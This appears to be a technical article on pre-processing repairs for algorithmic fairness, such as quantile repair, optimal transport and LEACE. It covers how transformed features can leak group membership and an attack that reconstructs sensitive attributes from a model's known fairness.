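Feldman and colleagues also wanted an outsider to be able to check an employer's data without seeing the employer's algorithm. Their test relies on the fact that a model with a large disparate impact gives away information about S. Suppose we guess that everyone the model selects belongs to the advantaged group and everyone it rejects belongs to the disadvantaged group. The balanced error rate of these guesses is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

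½ × (share of the disadvantaged group selected + share of the advantaged group rejected)

Write beta for the disadvantaged group's selection rate. If the disparate impact ratio is 0.8 or lower, the other group's rate is at least 1.25 × beta, so the gap between the rates is at least beta / 4. The balanced error rate equals ½ minus half of that gap. It is therefore at most

½ − beta / 8

The same steps work in reverse, so a model's ratio is 0.8 or lower exactly when its decisions, treated as guesses about S, have a balanced error rate at or below this threshold. If nobody can predict S from the features with an error that low, no model that selects a share beta of the disadvantaged group can fail the 80% rule.

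When the employer selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, guessing sex from these decisions gives a balanced error rate of (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40. This is below the threshold of 0.5 − 0.30 / 8 = 0.4625, as it must be with a selection ratio of 0.6. If the employer repairs the features until the best possible predictor of sex has a balanced error rate of 0.47, no model trained on them can produce a gap in selection rates of more than 1 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. A model that selects 30% of women would then select at most 36% of men, giving a ratio of at least 0.83.

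The same data would not pass for a more selective employer. If the employer selects 10% of women, the threshold rises to 0.4875. A 6-point gap could then mean selecting 16% of men, for a ratio of 0.625. The certificate therefore applies to a dataset at a given selection rate, and a later user can invalidate it by selecting fewer people. Feldman and colleagues estimate beta from the recorded outcomes and recommend using the lowest plausible value when it is uncertain. They also note that a company could evade the test by interviewing many members of the disadvantaged group without hiring them, which lowers beta and makes discrimination harder to detect.

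Selection rates matter just as much when someone computes the balanced error rate from one model's decisions. An employer who hires 1 in 1,000 women and 10 in 1,000 men has a selection-rate ratio of 0.1 but a balanced error rate of 0.4955. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) considers the extreme case of a model that rejects everyone, which has a balanced error rate of 0.5. It concludes that a high balanced error rate for one classifier does not rule out disparate impact unless we also know the selection rates.

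### Why one classifier cannot certify a dataset

The theorem concerns the best possible predictor of S, but an auditor has to train a real one. del Barrio and colleagues show what the auditor is trying to estimate:

lowest possible balanced error rate = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

Total variation distance is the largest gap in selection rates that any rule based on the features could produce. It also determines the minimum error for predicting S from the features, though a real classifier's error may be much higher. If an auditor's classifier has an error of 0.48, the features may contain little information about S, or the classifier may have failed to find it. A low error is more conclusive, because the auditor can turn the classifier into a selection rule with disparate impact. This shows only that such a rule exists, and the employer's model may be different.

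The choice of classifier can decide whether the data pass the test. In the earlier income example, everyone in group A earns $50,000 and group B is split between $20,000 and $80,000. Total variation distance is at its maximum of 1, since the rule "anything but $50,000 means B" is always right. But the two groups have the same average income, so a linear classifier trained with a convex loss cannot lower its loss by using income, and it predicts the same group for everyone. Its balanced error rate is 0.5, so the data pass the test even though an income cutoff can produce a disparity.

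This matters in practice because the test that Feldman and colleagues propose uses a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups with a weighted sum of the features. Minimising the balanced error rate directly is computationally intractable, so they minimise a convex substitute. Data treated with the correlation remover at full strength would therefore tend to pass a linear test even if nonlinear differences remained, and an auditor needs a nonlinear classifier to find them.

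Feldman and colleagues tried the test on original and repaired versions of Adult, German Credit and the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters from the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Almost every version that passed had a disparate impact ratio above the 0.8 threshold, and the few exceptions were very close to it. However, they used the same three kinds of model to predict both S and the outcome. The experiment therefore supports the test when the auditor's classifier is as capable as the decision-maker's, but provides weaker support when someone later trains a stronger model. They also note that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive.

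### Categories, ties and small groups

Quantile repair works only on values that have an order. Feldman and colleagues converted ordered categories to whole numbers and deleted unordered ones before running their experiments. Occupation, for example, has no natural order, so anyone who keeps that column has to treat it another way or leave a possible proxy in the data.

Ties are a problem even in ordered features. In the diploma column, 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a 1, and everyone else has a 0. The median distribution is 0 up to the 40th percentile, 0.5 from there to the 80th, and 1 above that. To match it, the repair must break ties at random, giving a third of group A's diploma holders a 1 and the other two-thirds a 0.5, although their records are identical.

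If the software gives tied people the same value, the distributions remain different. Applied literally, the formula gives people without a diploma 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Their repaired values would then reveal their group, whereas before the repair they all had 0.

People also can't be matched one to one when groups differ in size. Feldman and colleagues divide every group into as many quantile buckets as the smallest group has members, and represent each bucket by its median. If the smallest group has 20 people and the largest has 10,000, each bucket in the largest group contains 500 people, who all get the same repaired value even if their original scores differed. The smallest group's top bucket contains one person. If there were only these two groups, raising that person's score by 100 points would raise the repaired scores of the 500 people in the largest group's top bucket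 by 50 points.

Software packages differ in how they set the number of buckets and in what a lambda of 0 does. The R package fairmodels, documented in *Disparate impact remover*, counts the distinct values in each group and uses the smallest count as the number of buckets, up to a maximum of 101. If one group has only three distinct values, the other groups' values also collapse into three buckets. Even a lambda of 0 usually changes the data slightly, because the code replaces each value with its bucket's value. The MATLAB function in MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover* uses up to 100 quantiles, or fewer if the smallest group has fewer members. It blends the repaired value with the person's original value, so a lambda of 0 leaves the data unchanged.

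A nominally full repair can leave much of the disparity in place. In one example, MathWorks repairs five numeric features of the Adult data by race, trains a model on them and measures the disparate impact ratio relative to white people in separate test data. The ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.93 for American Indian and Eskimo people, but only from 0.61 to 0.67 for Black people. MathWorks does not explain the difference. One possible cause is ties, since two of the five features are capital gains and capital losses, and most people have neither. Another is that the groups may still differ in how the features combine.

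### Applying the repair to new people

To repair a new applicant's record, the employer must know the applicant's group, as with the correlation remover, and also their rank in that group. The natural approach is to store the quantile functions from the training data and look up new values in them, as the MathWorks function does.

Some versions of the repair assign new values only to people in the original sample. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, extend one such version to new people by interpolating between the observed values. Their extension assumes stationarity, meaning that new people come from the same unchanging population as the original sample.

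The version in AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source Python library, works differently. It uses the package BlackBoxAuditing, which PyPI's *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)* links to the paper by Feldman and colleagues. The AIF360 class implements only one operation, fit_transform, which computes a new repair from each dataset the user supplies and does not save it. If the user repairs training data and then test data, each repair has its own quantile functions and targets. According to the AIF360 documentation, the test data will receive the same treatment only if each group's features have the same distribution as in the training data.

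Small batches rarely meet that condition. Suppose a college trains a model on the repaired test scores, then receives applications from one woman who scored 750 and one man who scored 300. The stored quantile functions change their scores to 625 and 325. If the college instead computes a new repair from these two applicants alone, each is the only member of their group, so they have the same rank and get the same score. An applicant's repaired score, and perhaps the decision, then depends on who else is in the batch.

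Holistic AI's version has the same limitation, but it is harder to see. It has separate functions for fitting and transforming, which usually means the software learns something from the training data and reuses it. Here the fitting function does nothing, and the transforming function computes a new repair for every batch.

AIF360 also leaves the S column in the repaired dataset. Unless the user deletes it before training, the model can still use group membership directly.

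## Repairing several features together

The correlation remover and quantile repair treat each feature separately, so they miss information about S that lies in a combination of features. Suppose an employer records whether applicants have a diploma and whether they have a driving licence. In group A, half of the applicants have both and half have neither. In group B, half have only the diploma and half have only the licence.

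Half of each group has a diploma, and half of each group has a licence. Each column therefore has the same average and the same distribution in both groups, so neither method changes the data. Together, though, the two columns identify each person's group, because the values agree for everyone in group A and disagree for everyone in group B. Even a simple model that gives one point per qualification and requires two points selects half of group A and nobody in group B.

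### Sequential adjustment

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, repair the features one after another, taking account of those already repaired:

1. Put the features in some order.
2. For the first feature, find each person's rank within their group. Replace their value with the value at that rank among all people in the data.
3. For the second feature, find each person's rank among people with the same S and the same repaired first feature, and replace the value in the same way.
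4. Continue through the list, each time comparing people who share S and all the values repaired so far.

In symbols, with x̃ for repaired values and Fⱼ for the distribution of feature *j*,

x̃ⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹( Fⱼ(xⱼ | s, x̃₁, …, x̃ⱼ₋₁) )

Within every comparison group, ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so someone's comparison group can't be inferred from their rank. The repaired features are therefore jointly independent of S, and they are also independent of one another. If age is repaired first and prior arrests second, the repaired arrest count measures how high someone's arrest count is for their age and race.

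Yes-or-no features produce ties, which the method breaks by drawing a random rank from the range the tied people occupy. In the example, the diploma column stays as it is. Everyone in group A with a diploma also has a licence, so these people tie across the whole range, and the method gives a random half of them a licence. The same happens in every other comparison group. Each person then has an even chance of a licence, so a rule that requires both qualifications selects a quarter of each group. If the method processed the licence column first, it would randomise the diplomas instead.

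Johndrow and Lum create 50 repaired datasets and average the predictions to limit the effect of these draws on individuals. They also use regressions to estimate the ranks, since few people share exactly the same values on several features. The regressions let them handle small groups and numerical protected attributes such as parental income. However, if a regression is inaccurate, for example because it omits an interaction between two features, some information about S can survive the repair. Johndrow and Lum therefore check each regression and advise against automating the process.

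A simulation of 10,000 people with two features compared separate and sequential repair. In one group, the second feature rose much more steeply with the first than it did in the other group. A linear regression still gave that group a much longer tail of high predictions after separate repair, but the two groups' predictions had almost the same distribution after sequential repair.

They then removed information about race from six features in the COMPAS data: age, sex and four counts of past offences. A random forest trained on the result gave nearly the same distribution of risk scores to each race. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person who was rearrested above a random person who was not, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The false-positive rate fell from 24% to 18% for Black defendants and rose from 13% to 22% for white defendants. The gap therefore shrank from 11 percentage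 points to 4, but white defendants now had the higher rate.

### Matching people by optimal transport

Quantile repair minimises movement by matching people of equal rank, but several features have no single ranking. An applicant with more experience and a lower test score is neither above nor below another. del Barrio and colleagues match people directly:

1. Compute the squared distance between every person in group A and every person in group B, using all the features at once.
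2. Find the matching with the lowest total squared distance.
3. Move both members of each pair to the same point between them, weighted by the groups' shares of the population.

Both groups then have the same joint distribution, known as the Wasserstein barycenter. In the diploma example, every applicant in group A differs from every applicant in group B on exactly one qualification, so all matchings have the same total distance. If the groups are equally large, matching applicants who agree on the licence changes everyone's diploma value to 0.5 and leaves the licence column intact. Matching applicants who agree on the diploma does the reverse.

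When the groups differ in size, some people have several partners. Moving such a person to the average of their destinations leaves the groups slightly different. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split the person into weighted copies, one for each partner. They tested both versions on five numerical features of Adult, with sex as S. They trained the models on unrepaired data and repaired only the 2,500 test records.

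| Repair | Disparate impact ratio and error, logistic regression | Disparate impact ratio and error, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 and 20.6% | 0.48 and 16.8% |
| Each feature separately | 0.94 and 21.3% | 1.09 and 21.5% |
| Joint, averaged destinations | 0.94 and 21.8% | 1.10 and 22.7% |
| Joint, split copies | 1.00 and 20.8% | 1.00 and 20.5% |

Splitting gives a ratio of exactly 1 because it makes the two repaired groups identical. But the confidence intervals for separate repair also include 1, and differences in error of a point or less are small for 2,500 people. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that these five features needed joint repair.

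del Barrio and colleagues also identify a weakness in partial repair that moves everyone part of the way. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and group B's from 90 to 100. The two ranges don't overlap until lambda exceeds 0.89, so until then the scores still reveal the group perfectly. Their alternative, random repair, fully repairs each person with probability lambda and leaves everyone else unchanged. No model's selection rates can then differ by more than 1 − lambda, which is 11 percentage points at a lambda of 0.89. The price is a lottery over whose record changes.

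Joint repair needs far more data as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. With *d* continuous features, where *d* is at least five, the transport distance between a sample of *n* people and its population typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving that distance requires a sample 32 times as large for five features and 1,024 times as large for ten.

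A direct implementation can also run out of memory, because it stores a distance for every pair of people. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) could not run OTClean, a repair method based on optimal transport, on two of their three real datasets, even with 256 GB of memory.

A matching also covers only the people in the sample. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends the matching to new people by fitting a smooth map through the matched points. Langbridge and colleagues design their repair on a small research dataset and apply it to larger archives. To need less data, they repair one feature at a time within subgroups, which leaves combinations of features unrepaired.

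### LEACE: erasure without knowing a new person's group

Sequential adjustment and joint transport both require each new person's S. The method in *LEACE* does not, because its map, once fitted, uses the features alone. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the features, which means rotating and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Remove the direction along which the group averages differ.
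3. Reverse the whitening.

For a binary S, these steps reduce to a short formula. Write *d* for the list of gaps between the group averages, μ for the overall averages and Σ for the features' covariance matrix. Then

x′ = x − d × t(x), where t(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The correlation remover subtracts d(s − s̄). LEACE replaces *s*, the person's actual group, with *t*, a rescaled prediction from a linear regression of S on the features. The groups' average values of *t* differ by 1, so the subtraction closes the gap between the groups' averages on every feature.

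Suppose the groups differ in average experience but have the same average test score. LEACE leaves the test scores unchanged and replaces each applicant's experience with the value a linear regression predicts from their test score. Two applicants with the same score then have the same recorded experience, even if one has worked for 2 years and the other for 20.

This happens even if the original gap is tiny, because LEACE removes the whole direction. For an attribute with six categories, LEACE can remove five directions, which could erase all the information in a dataset with five features. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which LEACE turns every record into zeros even though the covariances are small.

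In the diploma example, the group averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the two columns together still reveal the group. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear model from recovering S, without destroying the data, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

The paper tested the method on short biographies, which the language model BERT had converted into lists of numbers. After erasure, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gender gap in its true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased data, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. The retrained result is the relevant one for pre-processing, because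 the downstream model always trains on the transformed features.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared gap between group averages in new data grows roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of people used for fitting.

They also prove that LEACE must leave a linear trace of S among people with the same outcome if outcome rates differ by group and the features still predict the outcome linearly. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay their loans, and that repayers score 10 points higher than defaulters in both groups. For the two groups' average scores to be equal, people in group B must score 3 points higher than people in group A with the same outcome. This is a linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the features' covariance with the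 outcome, but it cannot avoid this conflict.

He, Li and colleagues therefore propose TC-LEACE, which equalises the group averages within each outcome. Fitting the map requires S and Y, but applying it does not. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the outcome was a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube. Collapsed lungs appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the predictive performance that linear models had lost under LEACE. Its leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so the tests showed that it improves prediction, but not that it hides the tube better.

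### Removing only unjustified differences

TC-LEACE keeps the group difference that the outcome implies. A related aim is to keep differences that arise through features people accept as legitimate grounds for a decision. In the earlier pay example, an employer who considers experience legitimate would remove only the $6,000 premium and keep the $4,000 that reflected experience.

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, call such features admissible. Inadmissible features carry information about S and may not affect the decision, and a further category covers features unrelated to S. Their standard, justifiable fairness, requires that

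P(decision | do(S = s₀), do(K = k)) = P(decision | do(S = s₁), do(K = k))

for every set of features *K* that excludes S and includes all the admissible ones. Here "do" means setting a value by intervention instead of merely observing it. In other words, changing S must not affect the decision if the admissible features are held fixed.

The CausalPre system estimates what the data would look like if S could influence outcomes only through admissible features. It largely preserves the relationships among the features, but makes the outcome depend directly on only the admissible features and those unrelated to S. Estimating the full joint distribution becomes infeasible as the number of features grows, so CausalPre builds the estimate from small, overlapping sets of strongly related features. Unlike the methods that repair only features, it can change recorded outcomes.

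The paper's example is a set of hiring records for manual labour in which employers favoured men regardless of strength. CausalPre treats strength as admissible and corrects the hiring decisions. This does not necessarily produce demographic parity. If 60% of men and 30% of women are strong, and in the repaired records employers hire 70% of strong applicants and nobody else, the hiring rates are 42% for men and 21% for women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.5.

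The result therefore depends on how people classify the features, which can be hard to do. A postcode may reflect racial segregation, but it may also reflect the coming closure of a town's main factory. Important features may also be missing. Zheng and colleagues designed LatentPre for these cases. It adds a hidden variable that can affect both the outcome and some inadmissible features, but is independent of S. The software alternates between estimating the variable's value for each record and updating the model to fit those estimates. It then generates new training records and discards the hidden column.

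The researchers simulated misclassification by randomly choosing useful features that were admissible or unrelated to S and relabelling them as inadmissible. They simulated missing features by deleting such features. They altered one feature in Adult, one in COMPAS and six in Census-KDD, a dataset of 196,130 census records. They then trained random forests and neural networks on the repaired records and tested them on unrepaired ones.

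They measured predictive performance by AUC. To measure discrimination, they compared groups' odds of a favourable prediction among people with the same admissible features. This measure is zero if the odds are equal.

| Dataset | Misclassified features: fall in discrimination and AUC | Absent features: fall in discrimination and AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% and 0.2% | 75% and 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% and 0.5% | 50% and 0.3% |
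| Census-KDD | 77% and 4.2% | 83% and 2.6% |

LatentPre predicted outcomes better than rival repair methods, including CausalPre, in both tests. On Census-KDD with misclassified features, it beat the best rival by an average of 2.2%. But the misclassification test covers only cases where someone bans a legitimate feature. The opposite mistake, accepting a feature that carries discrimination, is more dangerous for the disadvantaged group. The discrimination measure would not detect it, because it compares only people with the same admissible features.

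In the repaired data, the hidden variable had almost no statistical relationship with sex or race, but the model was built on the assumption that it was independent of both. The test does not show that the variable represents a legitimate quality, such as resilience, the example Zheng and colleagues give.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it equalises across groups | Needs S for each new person? | Dependence on S that remains |
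|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential adjustment | Joint distribution of the features | Yes | Anything the regressions miss |
| Joint transport | Joint distribution of the features | Yes | Estimation error, which grows with the number of features |
| LEACE | Average of every feature | No | Differences in spread, combinations of features and averages within each outcome |
| CausalPre and LatentPre | Outcomes among people with the same permitted features | No, new records stay unchanged | Differences that pass through admissible features |

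## How models recover group membership from transformed features

The correlation remover uses each person's group to calculate their new values, and a model can sometimes work backwards from those values to the group. The transformed features may then reveal group membership better than the original features did.

Suppose three applicants in group A have 2, 4 and 6 years of experience, and three in group B have 5, 8 and 10. The averages are 4 and 7.67, so *b* is 3.67. The remover adds 1.83 years to everyone in group A and subtracts 1.83 from everyone in group B:

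| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2, 4, 6 | 3.83, 5.83, 7.83 |
| Group B | 5, 8, 10 | 3.17, 6.17, 8.17 |

Both groups now average 5.83, and the correlation is zero. But every value in group A ends in .83 and every value in group B ends in .17. The software shifts new applicants' values by the same amounts, so they get the same decimals. An applicant with 7 years of experience could belong to either group, but a transformed value of 8.83 can only come from group A.

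For any whole-number feature, the two groups get different decimals unless alpha × *b* is a whole number, which rarely happens in a large dataset. Partial repair at alpha = 0.1 removes only a tenth of the covariance and still reveals everyone's group, because the values in group A end in .18 and those in group B end in .82.

The transformation itself creates the decimals, unlike the nonlinear differences, which were already in the data and can remain when the correlation is zero. The decimals can add information about S only because the remover takes S as an input. If a method calculates new values from the features alone, anyone with the original features could do the same calculation, so the best guess of S from the new values can't be better than the best guess from the originals. This is the data processing inequality.

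Once a model has inferred someone's group, it can also undo the shift. The transformed table may therefore contain all the information in the original, including the S column that the last step of the algorithm deleted.

Even a feature that is almost uncorrelated with S can leak it after the transformation. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 500 people in group A and 501 in group B have a driving licence. Then *b* is 0.001, so the remover shifts the two groups' values by 0.0005 in opposite directions, which gives them different decimals.

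Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) simulated a similar case in *Confound-leakage*, a study of medical models, where researchers use the same subtraction to stop a diagnosis from depending on variables such as age. When a yes-or-no feature was split evenly between two groups, a decision tree could not identify the groups after the subtraction. They then swapped two of the feature's values, which made the split slightly uneven. The tree's AUC was now 0.52 without the subtraction and 1.00 with it, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

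### Tests on tabular foundation models

In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) found the same leak in standard fairness datasets. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many different tables. One of them, TabPFN, was trained on millions of synthetic tables (*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, 2026). For a new task, the user supplies labelled records as examples along with some unlabelled ones, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training, which is called in-context learning.

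Kenfack and colleagues used three such models: the second version of TabPFN and TabICL, both trained on synthetic data, and TabDPT, trained on real data. Their eight datasets were five American Community Survey tasks with 2018 data from Alabama, German Credit, a health survey about diabetes, and CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a celebrity's photo is labeled "attractive" from other labels describing the face.

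They applied Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover at full strength to both the examples and the test records. In five-fold cross-validation, they divided the data into five parts and tested the model on each part in turn, with the other four as examples. They ran the whole procedure ten times. To measure the leak, they also asked TabPFN and TabICL to predict S instead of the outcome. The results for TabPFN were:

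| Dataset | S | S predicted correctly, before and after | Gap in favourable predictions, before and after (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Gender | 77.2% and 100% | 14.2 and 26.8 |
| ACSEmployment | Gender | 64.0% and 100% | 1.1 and 3.9 |
| ACSMobility | Gender | 68.3% and 100% | 2.3 and 6.3 |
| German Credit | Age | 72.5% and 100% | 5.1 and 11.8 |
| ACSTravelTime | Gender | 75.9% and 100% | 9.8 and 9.8 |
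| ACSPublicCoverage | Gender | 91.4% and 100% | 1.8 and 1.6 |
| Diabetes | Race | 80.2% and 100% | 1.7 and 1.3 |
| CelebA | Gender | 84.7% and 100% | 14.5 and 13.2 |

TabICL also predicted S with at least 99.9% accuracy on every transformed dataset. These datasets consist largely of whole numbers, category codes and yes-or-no answers, the kinds of features that leak S most easily.

On ACSIncome, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the violation of demographic parity nearly doubled, from 14.21 to 26.81 on a scale of 0 to 100. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives them as 0.14% and 0.26%, so the percent signs there are a mistake.) The gap in true-positive rates rose even more, from 5.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy rose slightly, from 80.8% to 81.4%, as one would expect if the model had gained a useful feature.

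The gap in favourable predictions also rose on three other datasets, although one of them, German Credit, has fewer than 1,000 people and its figures varied widely between runs. The gap barely changed on ACSTravelTime and fell on the last three datasets, but by no more than about the normal variation between runs. Perfect recovery of S thus did not always increase disparity. A plausible reason is that knowing S helps a model only if S adds information about the outcome beyond the other features. On ACSPublicCoverage, TabPFN could already identify the gender of 91% of people from the original features, so the transformation could add little.

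The transformed data also fail the certification test of Feldman and colleagues with a balanced error rate of zero, the worst possible result. But if the test used a linear classifier, as they propose, the same data would get the best possible result.

### Transforming only the training data

Kenfack and colleagues recommend transforming the training examples but not the test records. On ACSIncome, this cut TabPFN's accuracy at predicting S from 100% to 53.8%. The model's income predictions were also fairer than with no intervention.

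The fall in recovery is weak evidence that the remedy hides S. The test records are the original ones, so they contain as much information about S as before, but they no longer match the training examples. In the experience example, a model would learn that values ending in .83 mean group A and values ending in .17 mean group B, and would then be tested on whole numbers, which lie exactly halfway between the two. It would do badly because its rule no longer applies, even though a model trained on the original features might do well.

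The results for ACSPublicCoverage fit this explanation. TabPFN's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 57.8%. Its F1 score, which measures how reliably a model finds the members of one group, fell to 0.1 out of 100, so the model must have put almost everyone in the other group. When both the examples and the test records were untransformed, the same model had identified gender correctly for 91.4% of people.

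The improvement in fairness can still be real, because it is in the predictions, not in the information the features contain. In the earlier pay example, a linear regression trained on the transformed data gives each year of experience its true weight of $1,000. Applying that weight to untransformed applicants produces a predicted gap of $4,000.

The remedy removes the unjustified $6,000 premium but keeps the difference that reflects experience. This gives up the remover's guarantee of equal average predictions, though some people will prefer the result. The employer also doesn't need to know a new applicant's group. No such formula exists for TabPFN, whose predictions depend on how it handles values between those in its examples. Kenfack and colleagues compare fairness for this variant only on ACSIncome, so their results provide limited support for a general recommendation.

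### Which models can use the leak

A linear model trained with a convex loss cannot use the decimals in the transformed features to recover group membership, because the groups' averages are equal. Adding nonlinear versions of these features, such as squares or narrow bins, before fitting the model removes this protection.

A decision tree can easily recover group membership from a transformed feature that had few original values. In the earlier diploma example, the transformed column contained −0.2 and 0.8 for group A and 0.2 and 1.2 for group B. Three cuts, at 0, 0.5 and 1, separate the groups completely. Whole-number features with many values are harder to use. An age column that runs from 17 to 90 would need almost 150 cuts, so a small tree would probably split on a yes-or-no column instead.

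Hamdan and colleagues compared several kinds of model on ten public datasets. They used the outcome itself as the variable to remove. If the subtraction worked, it should have made the outcome harder to predict, so better predictions pointed to a possible leak. Predictions improved with:

- decision trees on eight datasets
- random forests on seven
- neural networks on seven
- support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five

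Logistic regression got worse at predicting group membership, as it should. The researchers found no evidence that linear models leak this information, but they do not rule it out.

To test whether predictions improved because the subtraction had removed noise and revealed a genuine pattern, the researchers randomly shuffled each feature's values among people before the subtraction, so that the features contained no real information about the outcome. Nonlinear models still predicted the outcome far better than chance. In one dataset about bank customers, a tree with at most two levels of splits had an AUC of 0.48 on the shuffled features before the subtraction and 0.99 after it.

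In the same bank data, without shuffling, the typical feature after the subtraction had a correlation of 0.99 with its original version. He et al. reported similar correlations for their transformed features. Features can evidently look almost unchanged and still let a model recover the variable that the method was meant to remove.

Removing the outcome is an extreme case, since S is usually only loosely related to it. When Hamdan and colleagues instead removed simulated variables whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, random forests showed signs of a leak on five of the ten datasets.

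Features without telltale decimals can also reveal group membership if their distributions are skewed. Suppose 90% of people in each of two equally large groups have no capital gains, but a few large gains bring the averages to $500 in group A and $1,500 in group B. The remover adds $500 to everyone in group A and subtracts $500 from everyone in group B. The zeros, which revealed nothing before, become 500 in group A and −500 in group B, so the feature now identifies the group of people who had no gains.

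Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 speech measurements to predict which of 126 people had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They subtracted the effects of age, sex, education and depression so that the model would not rely on them. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but this was misleading because the model was apparently predicting ADHD largely from depression scores that the subtraction had leaked. When they subtracted only depression, the AUC was 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they shuffled the speech features first. All the features were continuous, so the researchers attribute the leak to the shape of their distributions.

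*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, a more recent study, reports a milder version of the same pattern. Predictions of cognitive test scores improved after the researchers removed sex, age and education. They attribute this to leakage, but the differences were small.

The evidence on boosted trees, which are often the most accurate models for tabular data, is less direct. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, paired the correlation remover with boosted trees on the five American Community Survey tasks, with race as S. They described the balance between accuracy and equalized odds as "lacklustre" on every dataset. They also chose the most accurate cutoff for each group in 1,000 models per dataset, then ranked the models by accuracy. On two of the five datasets, the most accurate model combined boosted trees with the correlation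 remover.

A leak of S could explain why a method that supposedly removes information produced the most accurate model. But these experiments measured accuracy and error rates, not how well the trees could recover S. Cruz and Hardt suggest other reasons why fairness methods sometimes improve accuracy, such as better generalisation to new data.

Newer foundation models include TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2. Greater accuracy is unlikely to stop them from recovering group membership, because the transformed data still contains that information and a better model should be at least as good at finding it. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds fairness into the model's training instead of relying on the user to transform the data.

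### Rounding, noise and maps that ignore S

Rounding can remove the decimals, but rounding the features before the transformation makes the leak worse, because it creates the regular spacing that the shift then disturbs. Hamdan and colleagues showed this with a random feature and an unrelated random outcome, again using the outcome as the variable to remove. A tree could not predict the outcome from the unrounded feature, either before or after the subtraction. When they rounded the feature first, the tree explained 70% of the variation in the outcome after the subtraction.

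Rounding after the transformation can work. In the experience example, it removes the decimals, leaving 4, 6 and 8 years in group A and 3, 6 and 8 in group B, and the averages differ by only a third of a year. But rounding undoes the repair of yes-or-no columns, such as the diplomas, and doesn't change the capital gains, since 500 and −500 are already whole numbers.

Random noise has a similar weakness. Suppose an employer adds normally distributed noise to the transformed years of experience. The noise's standard deviation determines how often someone could guess the group correctly from the decimals:

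| Standard deviation of noise | Correct guesses from one column | Correct guesses from nine such columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.25 years | 66% | 84% |
| 0.5 years | about 50% | about 51% |

The last column assumes independent noise and a simple majority vote. Half a year of noise hides the decimals and does little harm to a feature that ranges over decades. The same amount of noise in a diploma column would make about 16% of people with a diploma look more like people without one, and vice versa. For capital gains, even after adding noise with a standard deviation of $1,000, someone could guess the group correctly for 69% of the people who had no gains. Noise can therefore hide group membership in some columns with little damage to the feature, but in others it must be large enough to damage the feature.

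Quantile repair also takes S as an input, so its output can leak S in similar ways when the software handles ties badly or the user chooses partial repair.

A map that transforms new values without using S, such as LEACE, avoids this problem, but it leaves nonlinear traces of S and changes the data more than the correlation remover does. The simplest precaution when using the correlation remover is to choose a linear downstream model. With a nonlinear model, users can train the same type of model to predict S from the original features and then from the transformed ones, and reject the transformed data if accuracy rises.

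The shuffling test of Hamdan and colleagues can show whether the transformation itself causes the leak, but it can miss cases because shuffling a feature across the whole dataset also erases differences in its distribution between groups. In one of their simulations, the leak depended on such a difference, and the test detected it only when they shuffled values within each group.

### Reconstructing S from knowledge that a model is fair

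Someone without the transformed data may still be able to learn about S from the fact that a model is fair. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, designed an attack that targets the people in a model's training data. The attacker knows their original features, their outcomes and the model's predictions for them, and also has a separate sample of people whose S is known. The attack has two steps:

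1. Train a model on the separate sample to guess each target's group, with a confidence score for each guess.
2. Change the least confident guesses until the guessed groups are consistent with the model's known level of fairness.

Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants and announces that it approves men and women at equal rates. An attacker trying to infer each applicant's sex first guesses that 50 of the 100 are men, 35 of whom were approved, and 50 are women, 15 of whom were approved. If the announcement is true, some of these guesses must be wrong. The attacker could switch the labels of the ten approved "men" and ten rejected "women" with the lowest confidence scores, which would make both approval rates 50%.

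The second step raised the share of correct guesses from 81% to 86% on the Adult dataset, with a model adjusted for demographic parity. If the model's fairness has not been publicly announced, the attacker can estimate it on the separate sample.

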